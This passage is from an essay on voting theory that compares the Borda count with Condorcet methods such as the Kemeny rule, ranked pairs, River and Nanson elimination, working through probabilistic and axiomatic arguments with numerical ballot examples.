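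The mathematician John Kemeny proposed the same rule in 1959 without using probability, and most theorists call it the Kemeny rule. In *Sur diverses formes de la «règle de Condorcet» d'agrégation des préférences*, Monjardet (1990) calls it Condorcet's rule, gives about 25 equivalent definitions, and recounts the history of its many rediscoveries.

The Kemeny ranking, which is the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes, always puts a Condorcet winner first. If another candidate were immediately above the Condorcet winner, swapping the two would make the ranking agree with more votes on that pair and change no other pair, so the original ranking couldn't have been the Kemeny ranking.

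### Condorcet's instructions and their modern relatives

With three candidates in a cycle, the Kemeny rule drops the smallest majority, as Condorcet said. Young (1994) writes in *Optimal Group Decisions* that Condorcet "seems to have become confused" about cases with four or more candidates. Young's earlier article illustrates the problem with an example of 25 voters and four candidates. Each cell gives the number of voters who rank the row's candidate above the column's.

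| | above A | above B | above C | above D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 12 | 15 | 17 |
| B | 13 | – | 16 | 11 |
| C | 10 | 9 | – | 18 |
| D | 8 | 14 | 7 | – |

In his main text, Condorcet says to delete the propositions with the smallest majorities one after another. B over A goes first, with 13 votes. B still beats C, C beats D and D beats B, so D over B has to go too, with 14. The remaining propositions put A and B above C, and C above D, but leave the order of A and B undecided. If Condorcet meant us to reverse the rejected propositions, the result is ABCD, which agrees with 89 of the 150 judgements, one fewer than BACD.

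The deletion rule misses BACD because it rejects B over A too early. Every cycle in the table includes D over B, so rejecting that proposition alone would have removed them all. The Kemeny rule avoids the mistake by considering whole rankings instead of one proposition at a time.

In his preface, Condorcet tells electors to start from the largest majority instead. Ranked pairs, which the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, adds a step Condorcet left out, which is to skip any majority that would complete a cycle with those already accepted. Here we accept C over D, A over D, B over C and A over C, skip D over B, and accept B over A. This gives the ranking BACD, although ranked pairs and the Kemeny rule can give different rankings in other elections.

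Minimax is closer to the deletion rule. It amounts to deleting the smallest majorities until some candidate has no defeats left, and here it elects A as soon as B's majority over A is deleted.

In *The River Method*, Döring, Brill and Heitzig (2025) simplify ranked pairs. Their method, River, also works down from the largest majority, but it skips any majority against a candidate who has already lost an accepted contest. In Young's table it accepts only C over D, B over C and B over A, and it elects B. With m candidates it always accepts m − 1 majorities, which give exactly one chain of majorities from the winner to each rival.

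The chain answers any majority that prefers another candidate to the winner. D beats B by 14 to 11, but B beats C by 16 to 9 and C beats D by 18 to 7, both larger wins than D's. Döring and colleagues call a candidate immune if a chain like this answers every defeat. A is also immune, because B beats A by only one vote, while A beats D by 17 to 8 and D beats B by 14 to 11. Immunity therefore narrows the choice but can leave more than one candidate.

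Under River, unlike ranked pairs, adding a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same existing candidate never changes the winner, as long as no two majorities are the same size. Ties are also easier to handle under River. Deciding whether a candidate could win under some way of breaking ties is NP-complete for ranked pairs, as *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method* (2025) notes, so no known algorithm is fast for every large election. *Conquering the Multiverse* (Malanowski, 2024) gives a fast algorithm for River. These are good practical reasons to prefer River, but they have no bearing on which candidate is probably best.

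### Why the Kemeny rule is special among ranking methods

Young and Arthur Levenglick had already given another justification for the Kemeny rule in 1978, one that doesn't assume a true order. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) states their theorem that the Kemeny rule is the only ranking method that respects Condorcet's principle, treats all candidates alike and satisfies reinforcement. For rankings, reinforcement means that if two groups voting separately share some collective rankings, the merged group must choose exactly those. For example, if the House and the Senate both arrive at ABC, they must also arrive at ABC when they vote together.

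*Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) proves that if a method chooses only winners, treats all voters alike and all candidates alike, and elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, it violates reinforcement in some electorate of at most five voters. The Kemeny rule avoids this problem because it satisfies reinforcement for whole rankings rather than for winners alone. The 13 voters above elect A, with the ranking ABC. Suppose a second group has 7 ACB voters, 6 CBA and 6 BAC. It also elects A, but with the ranking ACB. In the merged group of 32, B beats both A and C by 17 to 15, so B wins even though each group elected A. This doesn't violate reinforcement for rankings, because the two groups produced different rankings.

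Young's second characterisation of the Kemeny rule uses a weaker form of Arrow's independence condition. If some candidates are consecutive in the collective ranking, their order must stay the same when the other candidates drop out. The Kemeny rule is the only ranking method that satisfies this condition together with reinforcement, equal treatment of voters and of candidates, and respect for unanimous preferences. In Young's earlier example with 100 voters, where the Borda winner changed twice as weak candidates withdrew, the Kemeny ranking is a, b, c, d, f, e. Removing the last three leaves a, b and c in the same order.

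### From the best ranking to the best candidate

An electorate filling one post may not care about the whole ranking. The probability that a candidate is best is the sum of the probabilities of all the rankings that put that candidate first. The candidate with the highest sum may not be the one at the top of the single most likely ranking.

Suppose 60 voters compare three candidates. C beats A and B by 31 to 29 each, and B beats A by 37 to 23. C is the Condorcet winner, but B wins the Borda count with 66 points to C's 62 and A's 52. The rankings agree with these numbers of votes, out of 180:

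| Best candidate | Rankings and votes in agreement |
|---|---|
| A | ACB 83, ABC 81 |
| B | BCA 97, BAC 95 |
| C | CBA 99, CAB 85 |

CBA is the most likely ranking. But if C is best, B is almost certainly second, so only one ranking with C first is plausible. If B is best, A and C are so close that either could be second, so two rankings with B first are plausible. B's chance of being best is proportional to r⁹⁷ + r⁹⁵, and C's to r⁹⁹ + r⁸⁵, where r = p/(1 − p) is the odds that a voter judges a pair correctly.

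| p | A is best | B is best | C is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 15% | 46% | 39% |
| 0.55 | 3% | 50% | 47% |
| 0.60 | 0.1% | 39% | 61% |

Which of the two winners is more likely to be the best candidate changes when p is about 0.556. The value estimated from the ballots is close to that, since 99 correct judgements out of 180 would be 55 per cent, so the two are almost equally likely to be best in this election.

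Procaccia, Reddi and Shah (2012) prove in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* that, for any fixed number of voters and candidates, the candidate most likely to be best is a Borda winner if p is close enough to ½. When p is near ½, each extra vote that agrees with a ranking adds almost the same small amount to that ranking's probability. When we add up the probabilities of all the rankings that put X first, the comparisons among X's rivals cancel out, because each appears equally often in both directions. This leaves only the votes for X against each rival, and their sum is X's Borda count.

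This answers an objection that Condorcet had pressed since 1788, that votes about a third candidate are irrelevant to the choice between two. On his own model, they are evidence. But the evidence is limited. In the example, the odds that C rather than B is best are

r² × (1 + r⁻¹⁴)/(1 + r⁻²).

The r² comes from C's two-vote lead over B. The fraction comes from the votes about A, where B's lead is 14 and C's is 2. If one of three candidates beats both others, this fraction is always more than ½, so the indirect votes always reduce the Condorcet winner's odds by less than half, however lopsided those votes are. The effect of the direct lead has no such limit. When p is 0.6, a lead of two votes multiplies the odds by 2.25, which is more than enough to offset that reduction.

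Condorcet's example of 81 ballots, which he used against Borda, supports his choice of A on this test. A beats B by one vote, while A leads C by 39 and B leads C by 57. Let p be the probability that a voter judges a pair of candidates correctly. Unless p is near ½, C is almost certainly the worst candidate, and the odds between A and B depend almost entirely on their direct vote. If p is 0.6, the odds are 3 to 2 that A is better than B. B is more likely than A to be the best candidate only if p is below about 0.515.

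The size of the electorate also matters. With 600 voters instead of 60, in the same proportions, the value of p at which C overtakes B falls from 0.556 to about 0.506. Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, point out that for this reason no single value of p is near enough to ½ for electorates of every size. The Borda winner is a serious contender in a small committee of poor judges, but in an election with millions of voters, Young's model almost always favours the Condorcet winner unless the voters are barely more accurate than a coin toss.

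Procaccia and colleagues still have a case for concentrating on noisy votes. If voters are accurate, any reasonable method will find the truth with little data, so the choice of method matters most when votes are noisy. In experiments, their generalisation of the Borda count also did better than other methods at more realistic levels of error, while choosing the top candidates from the most likely ranking did poorly.

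Young's calculation of the best candidate needed a correction. Elkind and Shah think he let the other candidates form cycles in the supposed true order. This makes no difference with three candidates, because the other two can't form a cycle. With four or more candidates and p close to 1, the corrected calculation picks the top candidate in a Kemeny ranking, while the version that allows cycles picks a candidate whose defeats have the smallest total margin. Both pick the Condorcet winner when there is one.

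According to Truchon (2006), in *Borda and the Maximum Likelihood Approach to Vote Aggregation*, Condorcet himself distinguished the most likely ranking from the candidate most likely to be best. Young speculated that Condorcet knew or suspected that his theory could favour Borda's method, and kept quiet to snub a rival. The distinction in the Essay makes this possible, but Young's claim about Condorcet's motives is a guess.

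### If voters err in other ways

As noted earlier, the pairwise judgements on a ranked ballot can't be independent. The usual fix is to imagine a voter who judges each pair separately and starts again whenever the results form a cycle. With three candidates, a cycle occurs with probability p(1 − p), or 24 per cent of the time if p is 0.6. This probability is the same whichever ranking is true, so the calculations above still hold. But the model is a strange description of how people form opinions, and Elkind and Shah call it "somewhat unrealistic".

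Real ballots fit a very noisy version of the model, with p close to ½, better than an accurate one. *Who is in Your Top Three?* (2019) compares how many candidates voters should approve to reveal the result with the fewest ballots. In practice, the best number often behaves as it does in the model when p is close to ½. This supports Borda's side, but only in electorates small enough for the difference to matter.

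Equal skill is another doubtful assumption. Young considers a central bank committee on which two members have been right 90 per cent of the time and three have been right 60 per cent of the time. The best rule weights each member's vote by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is that member's probability of being right. Each of the two stronger members then has about 5.4 times the vote of a weaker one, and together they outvote the other three. The same weights work for the Kemeny rule. A committee may be able to estimate the weights from its past decisions, but an ordinary electorate has no such record, and few people would accept unequal votes if it did.

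The choice between Borda and Condorcet depends most on whether all pairs of candidates are equally hard to judge. Voters probably confuse two similar candidates more often than they confuse the best with the worst. Truchon assumes that the odds of a correct judgement are r for neighbours in the true order, r² for candidates two places apart, r³ for three, and so on. The most likely ranking is then the Borda ranking, whatever the value of r.

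In the example with 13 voters, a vote that agrees with a ranking about its first and last candidates now counts twice. ABC scores 8 + 11 + 2 × 6 = 31, but BAC scores 5 + 6 + 2 × 11 = 33 and becomes the most likely ranking. BAC gains because B's 11 to 2 win over C now counts twice towards BAC but still only once towards ABC. Truchon's result holds only if the odds grow at exactly this rate. If they grow more slowly, the Kemeny ranking can remain the most likely, so showing that distant pairs are easier to judge isn't enough to justify the Borda count.

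*Voting rules as statistical estimators* (Pivato 2011) describes a model, equivalent to one Young published in 1986, in which the Borda winner is the most likely to be the best candidate whenever p is above ½. Voters recognise with probability p that the best candidate is better than each rival, but they choose between any two rivals at random. Votes between two candidates are therefore uninformative if a third is best, and only each candidate's total of pairwise votes matters. In the 60-voter example, B's odds over C become r⁶⁶⁻⁶², or about 5 to 1 if p is 0.6. The model assumes that voters have some ability to tell the best candidate from the second-best but none to tell the second-best from the worst, which is hard to believe of most electorates.

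According to *Objective Social Choice* (2020), Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2005 that every scoring rule, including plurality, picks the candidate most likely to be best under some model of how voters err. A rule's optimality under one such model is therefore a weak reason to use it until someone shows that voters actually err as the model assumes.

Condorcet methods lack even this justification if the model specifies only who is best and makes the ballots independent given that. Probabilities from separate groups then multiply, so a candidate who is most likely to be best in both groups is also most likely to be best when they are merged. This property is called reinforcement. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) concludes that, among methods that treat candidates alike and don't change erratically as the votes change, only scoring rules can satisfy it. The conclusion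 doesn't apply to Young's model because the errors there depend on the whole true order, including the order of the losers.

### If there is no best candidate

Young thinks the search for a correct answer makes most sense when voters share an aim but disagree about the means, as when they choose which of three policies will reduce crime most for the money. It makes less sense when they disagree about what matters. Even with shared standards, there may be no best candidate. If A is better than B on two of three equally important criteria, B better than C on two, and C better than A on two, the true comparisons form a cycle, and no candidate is better than both of the others. Elkind and Shah's model allows for this, since a best candidate exists in it only if one is truly better than each of the others.

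Young defends the Kemeny rule as a compromise when voters disagree about values. Kemeny measured the distance between two rankings by the number of pairs they order differently. The Kemeny ranking has the smallest total distance from the ballots, which makes it a kind of median. Minimizing the total squared distance instead gives a kind of mean. With 21 ABC, 5 BCA, 4 CAB and 11 CBA ballots, the median is ABC, the ranking chosen by a majority of voters, but the mean is BAC. Young prefers the median because the 11 CBA voters pull the mean towards B mainly through their unusual liking for C.

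Someone who wants a compromise doesn't have to share that preference. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (2024) shows that the mean also satisfies reinforcement and treats candidates alike, and gives it its own axiomatic characterisation. But the mean violates Condorcet's principle, because in this example it ranks B above A even though A has 21 of the 41 first places.

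## The modern case for the Borda count

Young, who justified Condorcet's method in 1988, had justified the Borda count fourteen years earlier. He proved in 1974 that it is the only way of choosing winners from rankings that meets four conditions, none of which mentions points or a true order of merit. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* gives the conditions for collective rankings. For winners alone they are:

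- **Neutrality.** The method treats all candidates alike, as in May's theorem.
- **Faithfulness.** If there is only one voter, that voter's first choice wins.
- **Cancellation.** If every pair of candidates ties, all the candidates tie.
- **Reinforcement.** If two groups voting separately share some winners, the merged group elects exactly those shared winners.

The Borda count satisfies reinforcement because when two groups of voters merge, each candidate's new total is the sum of their totals in the two groups. A candidate with the highest total in both groups therefore has the highest total overall, and any candidate who trailed them in either group also trails them overall.

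To see why the conditions lead to the Borda count, suppose two electorates, P and Q, have the same margin of victory in every pair of candidates, and R is Q with every ballot reversed. Merging R with either P or Q makes every pair tie. By cancellation, all the candidates then tie for the win, and by reinforcement, adding a completely tied group to an electorate doesn't change its winners. Adding Q and R to P therefore keeps P's winners, and adding P and R to Q keeps Q's winners. Both produce the same combined electorate, so P and Q must have the same winners, which means the result depends only on the pairwise margins.

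Neutrality then requires a three-way tie on the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB, so adding such a cycle can't change a result either. With three candidates, if two electorates of the same size have the same Borda totals, adding cycles to one can make its pairwise margins match the other's. The result therefore depends only on the Borda totals. Faithfulness ensures that high totals win rather than low ones.

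A supporter of Condorcet can accept neutrality, faithfulness and cancellation, which minimax and the Kemeny rule also satisfy. The disagreement is about reinforcement.

### Nine voters

A small example shows why no method can satisfy both reinforcement and the Condorcet criterion if it treats all voters alike and all candidates alike.

| Group | Ballots | A against B | A against C | B against C |
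|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 ABC, 2 BCA, 2 CAB | 4–2 | 2–4 | 4–2 |
| Second | 2 BAC, 1 ABC | 1–2 | 3–0 | 3–0 |
| Merged | All nine | 5–4 | 5–4 | 7–2 |

The first group must produce a three-way tie. In the second, B beats both rivals, so the Condorcet criterion requires B to win. B is the only winner the two groups share, so reinforcement requires the nine voters together to elect B. But A beats both rivals by 5 to 4 in the merged group, so the Condorcet criterion requires A to win. The Borda count elects B, with 11 points to A's 10 and C's 6.

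The cycle changes the Condorcet winner to A. It gives A a net gain of two votes against B, which turns a one-vote defeat into a one-vote victory. A also has a net loss of two votes against C, but it had led C by three, so it still wins by one.

Defenders of Condorcet can reply that although the first group is tied, it isn't indifferent between A and B, because four of its six members prefer A. If C weren't standing, the group would elect A. Darlington gives a similar answer to a journal referee who objected to an example in which six new voters change the Condorcet winner, even though they give each candidate two first, two second and two third places. Because the third candidate was well behind, Darlington sees the contest as between the other two, and four of the six new voters preferred the one who gained.

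I find it hard to reject that reply outright, but accepting it means giving up an attractive property. Two districts can each count B among their winners, yet B can lose when they pool their ballots. Reinforcement also doesn't favor the Borda count over other scoring rules, since all of them, including plurality, satisfy it.

### Voters who lose by turning up

Condorcet methods have similar trouble with participation, the requirement that voting sincerely never give a voter a worse result than staying home. Every scoring rule that breaks ties in a fixed order satisfies it. An extra ballot can change the winner only if it gives the new winner more points than the old one, which means that the voter prefers the new winner.

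The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with at least four candidates and 25 voters, every method that meets the Condorcet criterion violates participation in some election. Minimax can violate it with only seven voters. If two voters rank the candidates CABD, two BDCA, one ABDC and one DCAB, then B and C tie. When a seventh voter with the ranking ABCD joins them, C wins alone, even though that voter prefers B to C.

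| Candidate | Worst defeat without the seventh voter | Worst defeat with the seventh voter |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1–5 | 2–5 |
| B | 2–4 | 2–5 |
| C | 2–4 | 3–4 |
| D | 1–5 | 1–6 |

Without the seventh voter, B and C tie under minimax. If the rule breaks the tie for B, the seventh voter gets their second choice by staying home and their third choice, C, by voting. If it breaks the tie for C, a seventh voter with the ranking DCBA has the same problem, because voting changes the winner from C to B.

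Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, prove that with four candidates minimax can avoid the paradox only in electorates of up to six voters, and the Kemeny rule only up to three. Moulin had shown that no Condorcet method can always avoid it with 25 voters, and Brandt and his co-authors lowered that number to 12, the smallest possible. They wrote the two requirements, electing the Condorcet winner and avoiding the paradox, as a logical formula and had a computer search for a method that satisfied it. The search found none for 12 voters and led to a proof that people can check by hand. With four candidates and up to 11 voters, it found a method that meets both requirements and agrees with minimax in 99.8 per cent of cases.

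A voting rule for a small committee can therefore have both properties. With only three candidates, a rule can have both for any number of voters, since Moulin showed that minimax with a fixed tie-breaking order satisfies participation in that case.

Nobody has good figures for how often the fault would affect real voters. Darlington observes that researchers who study such anomalies almost never ask how likely they are in practice. The fault can't happen if there is a Condorcet winner both with and without the extra voters, so it requires a cycle or a tie in at least one of the two elections. Suppose some voters with the same ranking join an election and the Condorcet winner changes from X to Y. Since X beat Y before they joined and loses to Y afterwards, they must prefer Y to X, so voting has helped them.

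### Cancelling the cycles

Donald Saari has made the most ambitious modern case for Borda. Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) credits this work with strong arguments for the method and describes a recent swing towards it. Saari (1999), in *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes*, divides every three-candidate profile into four parts:

| Part | Effect on the result |
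|---|---|
| Kernel: equal numbers of all six rankings | None, because everything ties |
| Basic | Pairwise votes and all scoring rules agree |
| Condorcet: cycles such as ABC, BCA, CAB | Changes pairwise votes but no scoring rule |
| Reversal: built from opposite rankings such as ABC and CBA | Changes scoring rules other than Borda's, but no pairwise result |

The Borda count is the only scoring rule that neither cycles nor reversals affect. Saari concludes that it finds the result all the methods would agree on if the sources of conflict were removed. Whenever the Borda and Condorcet winners differ, he blames the pairwise vote. A balanced cycle puts each candidate in each place exactly once, so he thinks it should count as a tie and have no influence on the result.

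Condorcet used his 81 ballots to show that no scoring rule could elect A, but on this view they support B. The ballots are 30 ABC, 1 ACB, 29 BAC, 10 BCA, 10 CAB and 1 CBA. Removing ten cycles of ABC, BCA and CAB, and one cycle of ACB, CBA and BAC, leaves 20 ABC and 28 BAC, so B beats A by eight votes. The cycles had given A a net nine votes against B, which is why A beats B by 41 to 40 on the full set of ballots.

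Zwicker (1991), in *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, reached a similar division by treating an election as an electrical circuit. The candidates are the nodes, and the margins between them are currents. One part of the current runs around in loops. The other depends only on the Borda totals: with m candidates, it gives X a margin over Y of

2 × (X's Borda total − Y's Borda total)/m.

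On the 81 ballots, B leads A by 109 Borda points to 101, which gives B a margin of 16/3 over A in the non-cyclic part of the vote. The cyclic part gives A a margin of 19/3, so A beats B by one vote overall. These figures differ from those for whole ballots because even a single ABC ballot contains a small cyclic part. Once all the cyclic parts are removed, the pairwise majorities always follow the Borda order, however many candidates there are.

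### Risse and Saari

In *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, Mathias Risse (2005) disputes the claim that cycles should cancel and defends the Kemeny rule as a reasonable method, though not the only one. He accepts that two opposite ballots cancel, since they contribute one vote to each side of every pair. But removing ABC, BCA and CAB takes two votes from A against B and only one from B against A. Each candidate loses one first, one second and one third place, so their standing by places is unchanged even though their standing by pairs is not. Calling the removal neutral therefore assumes that places are what matter.

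Saari also argued that pairwise voting ignores the fact that voters have consistent rankings. Suppose three voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 2 to 1. Their ballots might be ABC, BCA and CAB, but the same totals could come from ABC, CBA and a contradictory ballot with A over B, B over C and C over A. In that case the first two would cancel, and a cycle would be the natural result. Five combinations of three ballots produce these totals, and four of them contain at least one contradictory ballot. Saari concluded that pairwise results reflect irrational voters who don't exist.

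Risse replies that this can't favour Borda. If every voter has a ranking, the contradictory ballots are irrelevant. If some don't, he says, the Borda count doesn't apply, because it needs rankings. Saari answers the second point in a note to *Which is better* (2006). A Borda total is a sum of pairwise votes, so we can calculate it for contradictory ballots too, and a cyclic ballot gives every candidate the same number of points.

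That answer is correct, but it doesn't refute Risse's first point. When all the voters have rankings, a majority they actually formed shouldn't be discarded just because other ballots could have produced the same totals. *Which is better* also objects that Risse's use of "reasonable" lacks substance because it can cover methods that elect candidates voters don't want. This objection has some force against Risse's tolerance of several methods, but it doesn't show that cycles should cancel.

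Cancelling cycles assumes the point at issue if its only justification is that every candidate occupies every place once. Young's conditions provide a better reason. Neutrality makes the cycle a tie, and under reinforcement, adding a tied group to other voters doesn't change their result. This argument isn't circular, because someone can accept reinforcement without having thought about Borda. But it depends on treating a tied group as having no opinion, which is safe with two candidates and doubtful with three. A group split 40 to 40 between two candidates has no collective preference between them. The six voters in the cycle, however, do have a collective preference between A and B, and it would decide the election if C withdrew.

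Saari also objected to the instability of the Kemeny rule. Suppose that of 100 voters, 25 rank the candidates BAC, 25 ACB, 30 CBA and 20 ABC. A beats C by 70 to 30, while B beats A and C beats B, each by 55 to 45. The Kemeny rule produces a tie between the rankings ACB and BAC. Adding one ACB ballot puts B last, while adding one BCA ballot instead puts B first. The Borda order is A, B, C in all three cases, with A 15 points ahead of B on the original ballots.

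Risse answers that a single vote can always decide a close majority election, and that a method's odd consequences don't refute it unless they outweigh the reasons for using it. This reply is fair but limited. One ballot can also change the Borda order, but it can move a candidate from first to last only if all the totals are close. The Borda order's stability is an advantage in this example, though it ranks A above B even though 55 voters prefer B. In 2006, Truchon described the controversy as still very much alive.

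### Never electing a Condorcet loser

A firmer advantage of the Borda count over other scoring rules is that it can't elect a candidate who loses to every rival head-to-head. Such a candidate gets less than half the votes in each contest and therefore finishes below the average Borda total, so another candidate must finish above the average.

Fishburn and Gehrlein (1976) first showed, in *Borda's rule, positional voting, and Condorcet's simple majority principle*, that no other scoring rule has this guarantee. Suppose there are three candidates, and a ballot gives 1 point for first place, s for second and 0 for last. A candidate can tie with both rivals by coming first on half the ballots and last on the rest, for an average of ½ a point, or by coming second on every ballot, for an average of s points. The average over all candidates is (1 + s)/3. The candidate with first and last places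 is above that average if s is below ½, and the candidate with second places is above it if s is above ½. In each case, the above-average candidate can win while tying with both rivals, and a few extra ballots can turn the ties into defeats without changing the winner.

For example, suppose s is 0.6, six voters rank the candidates BAC, six rank them CAB and one ranks them BCA. A loses to both B and C by 7 to 6, but wins with 7.2 points to B's 7 and C's 6.6.

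Doi and Nakamura asked whether rules close to Borda's are at least safer than the rest. They quote calculations from 2000 for elections with 101 voters that have a Condorcet loser:

| Value of second place, s | Chance of electing the Condorcet loser |
|---|---|
| 0 (plurality) | 4.7% |
| 0.2 | 1.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 (Borda) | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 4.5% |

Being closer to Borda helps on average, but Doi and Nakamura prove that it doesn't help in every election. For any two different scoring rules other than Borda's, each elects a Condorcet loser in some election where the other doesn't. Even a rule with s at 0.499 sometimes elects a Condorcet loser when plurality doesn't. The Borda count is the only scoring rule that is never worse than another on this test and sometimes better.

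These results are a strong reason to replace plurality with the Borda count, as Borda himself wanted, but a much weaker reason to prefer it to Condorcet methods. Black's rule, Nanson's method and the Kemeny rule never elect a Condorcet loser either, and they elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Only some Condorcet methods, such as minimax, can elect a Condorcet loser.

### Maskin's weaker independence condition

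Maskin defends the Borda count by relaxing Arrow's independence condition, which the method violates. His weaker condition allows the collective ranking of X and Y to depend on how many candidates each voter ranks between them, as well as on which of the two the voter prefers.

He first argues that this weaker condition still prevents vote-splitting. In an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40 per cent of voters rank Trump first, Kasich second and Rubio third; 35 per cent rank Kasich first, Trump second and Rubio third; and the remaining 25 per cent rank Rubio first, Kasich second and Trump third. Trump wins under plurality, although 60 per cent prefer Kasich to him. If the last group moved Rubio to the bottom, Kasich would win with 60 per cent of first places. Nobody ranks Rubio between the other two before or after the move, so Maskin's condition requires Trump and Kasich to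 finish in the same order both times. Plurality violates this condition, as do run-offs.

His second argument is that when a voter ranks other candidates between two candidates, this is evidence of how strongly the voter prefers one of the two to the other. Suppose three candidates would give a voter satisfaction of 10, 6 and 1, but we don't know which candidate has which value. If the voter ranks Z between X and Y, the gap between X and Y is 9. If Z is above or below both, the gap is only 4 or 5. The same holds on average for any values, as long as we have no prior reason to tell the candidates apart. Maskin doesn't need Laplace's assumption that merits are evenly spread, but his own assumption establishes only that the gap is larger on average when a candidate is in between, not that it is twice as large.

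The condition requires equal steps. The ballots XYZ and ZXY both put X directly above Y, so they must count equally in deciding between X and Y. Under a scoring rule, the first gives X a lead of 1 − s and the second a lead of s, and these are equal only if s is ½. Maskin proves more generally, without assuming a scoring rule, that the Borda count is the only continuous method that meets the weaker independence condition, Arrow's other conditions, May's conditions and a mild form of reinforcement. This form of reinforcement requires only that when separate groups arrive at the same complete ranking without ties, the merged group keeps the same winner.

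Later work shows how much the extra conditions matter. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs methods for three candidates that meet Maskin's independence condition and other sensible requirements but are far from the Borda count. However, *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves that, with more than three candidates, the Borda count is the only method that treats voters alike and candidates alike, satisfies Maskin's condition and respects unanimous preferences.

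Critics can object that Maskin's definition of a spoiler is too narrow, because it covers a candidate who changes the result by moving from the bottom of some ballots to the top but not one who does so by moving into the middle. In the earlier election with three ABC and two BAC ballots, B overtakes A when the last two voters move C up to second place. A losing candidate has then decided the election without splitting the vote, since C takes no first places from anybody. Maskin regards the change as legitimate evidence that the two voters strongly prefer B to A. Someone who wanted independence because losing candidates shouldn't matter will think that his version of the condition no longer serves its purpose.

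### Look-alike candidates

The evidence from candidates in between is least reliable when parties can choose who stands. Suppose B's party nominates k extra candidates who closely resemble B but are slightly less popular, so that every voter ranks them directly below B. Voters who prefer B to A now put B k + 1 places above A, while the others still put A one place above B. If b is the share of voters who prefer B, then B beats A on points when

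b(k + 1) > 1 − b, or b > 1/(k + 2).

One look-alike lets B win with just over a third of the voters, and four let B win with just over a sixth. Each of these fractions is one minus Borda's own threshold for a safe plurality. The look-alikes help B under the Borda count, whereas under plurality they would hurt B by dividing B's votes.

Under the Borda count, almost any candidate can win if enough others are added. If candidate X is above each rival on at least one ballot, each newcomer placed directly below X on every ballot raises X's total by at least one point more than any existing rival's. With enough newcomers, X has the highest total.

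Darlington discusses an example that a journal referee had offered in support of Borda. Of 2,001 voters, 1,001 rank the candidates ABCDEF and 1,000 rank them BCDEFA. A beats every other candidate by one vote, but B is first or second on every ballot and wins the Borda count by 9,004 points to 5,005. The referee thought it obvious that B should win. Darlington answers that similar ballots could arise if A stood slightly to one side of the political centre and the other five stood close together on the opposite side, a little further out. The presence of C, D, E and F, all near-copies of B, would then have turned A's narrow win over B into a heavy defeat under the Borda count. B's supporters could also have produced these ballots by falsely ranking A last.

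Extra candidates also make that tactic more powerful. Suppose everyone agrees that A and B are the best of six candidates, and 55 per cent prefer A. Darlington calculates that B wins if only 2.7 per cent of all voters, drawn from B's supporters, falsely rank A last.

Michael Dummett, whom Risse quotes with approval, defends the Borda count on the grounds that it estimates how strongly a voter prefers one option to another from the number of options ranked between them. More options make the estimate less crude, so we should expect them to change the result. This is a good answer if the new options differ from one another, but it fails for copies. If a voter prefers B to A, learning that the voter also prefers B's near-twin to A tells us hardly anything more about how strongly the voter prefers B to A. Maskin's argument has the same weakness. It assumes that we can't tell the candidates apart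 when we choose the voting method, but parties choose their candidates afterwards, when they know how the method works.

Pairwise voting is much harder to exploit this way. If A beats B and everyone ranks the look-alikes directly below B, A beats them too and remains the Condorcet winner.

### Eliminating candidates by their Borda totals

Nanson had already shown that Borda totals can find the Condorcet winner if we use them to eliminate candidates in rounds. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* generalises the idea and compares three versions. In each round, Baldwin's rule removes the candidates with the lowest total, the strict Nanson rule removes everyone below the average, and the Nanson rule also removes those exactly at the average. All three recalculate the totals after each round.

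The central theorem is that a method of this kind meets the Condorcet criterion if and only if it never removes a candidate whose total is above the average. The totals alone can't rule out that such a candidate is the Condorcet winner. In the second group of three from the nine-voter example, A is one point above the average but loses to B. Adding the six voters in the cycle leaves every candidate as far from the average as before but makes A the Condorcet winner. A method that removed A because of that total would therefore sometimes remove a Condorcet winner.

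The same example shows where these methods depart from Young's conditions. They eliminate C first in both the second group and the merged group. B then beats A by 2 to 1 in the second group, but A beats B by 5 to 4 in the merged group. The cycle is a tie while C remains, so it doesn't affect the first elimination, but once C is gone it favors A over B and decides the second. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* proves that no method in this class can satisfy reinforcement for complete rankings. It uses a weaker requirement instead, that if two groups agree on an elimination, merging them must preserve it. Together with versions of Young's other conditions and a rule for continuing after each elimination, this leads to methods that use Borda totals and always elect a Condorcet winner, although none of the conditions refers to one.

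Baldwin's rule and the two Nanson rules differ when candidates tie head-to-head. If a candidate loses to nobody and beats at least one rival, Baldwin's rule and the strict Nanson rule always include that candidate among the winners. If a candidate beats nobody and loses to at least one rival, both Nanson rules always place that candidate in the bottom group. Only the strict Nanson rule does both, which is a reason to prefer it in small committees, where ties are common.

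A supporter of Borda gives up a good deal by accepting any of these methods. They satisfy the Condorcet criterion, so they can't guarantee participation with four or more candidates. Darlington also leaves Nanson's method off a short list of methods under which raising a candidate on some ballots can never make that candidate lose. In return, the methods resist look-alikes whenever there is a Condorcet winner, and one study of three-candidate elections found Baldwin's and Nanson's rules less open to manipulation than scoring rules. Votes are also harder to count under these methods. According to *Recursive Borda Aggregation*, Marquette, Michigan, used one for municipal elections but repealed the ordinance in 1933 because the counting was so complicated.

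## How often the two methods disagree

Borda and Condorcet both argued from invented ballots. How much their dispute matters in practice depends on how often real voters produce a Condorcet winner, how often the Borda count elects someone else when they do, and whether the methods in general use do any better. For a long time theorists had few real ballots, so they worked out the answers for imaginary voters.

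### Voters who rank at random

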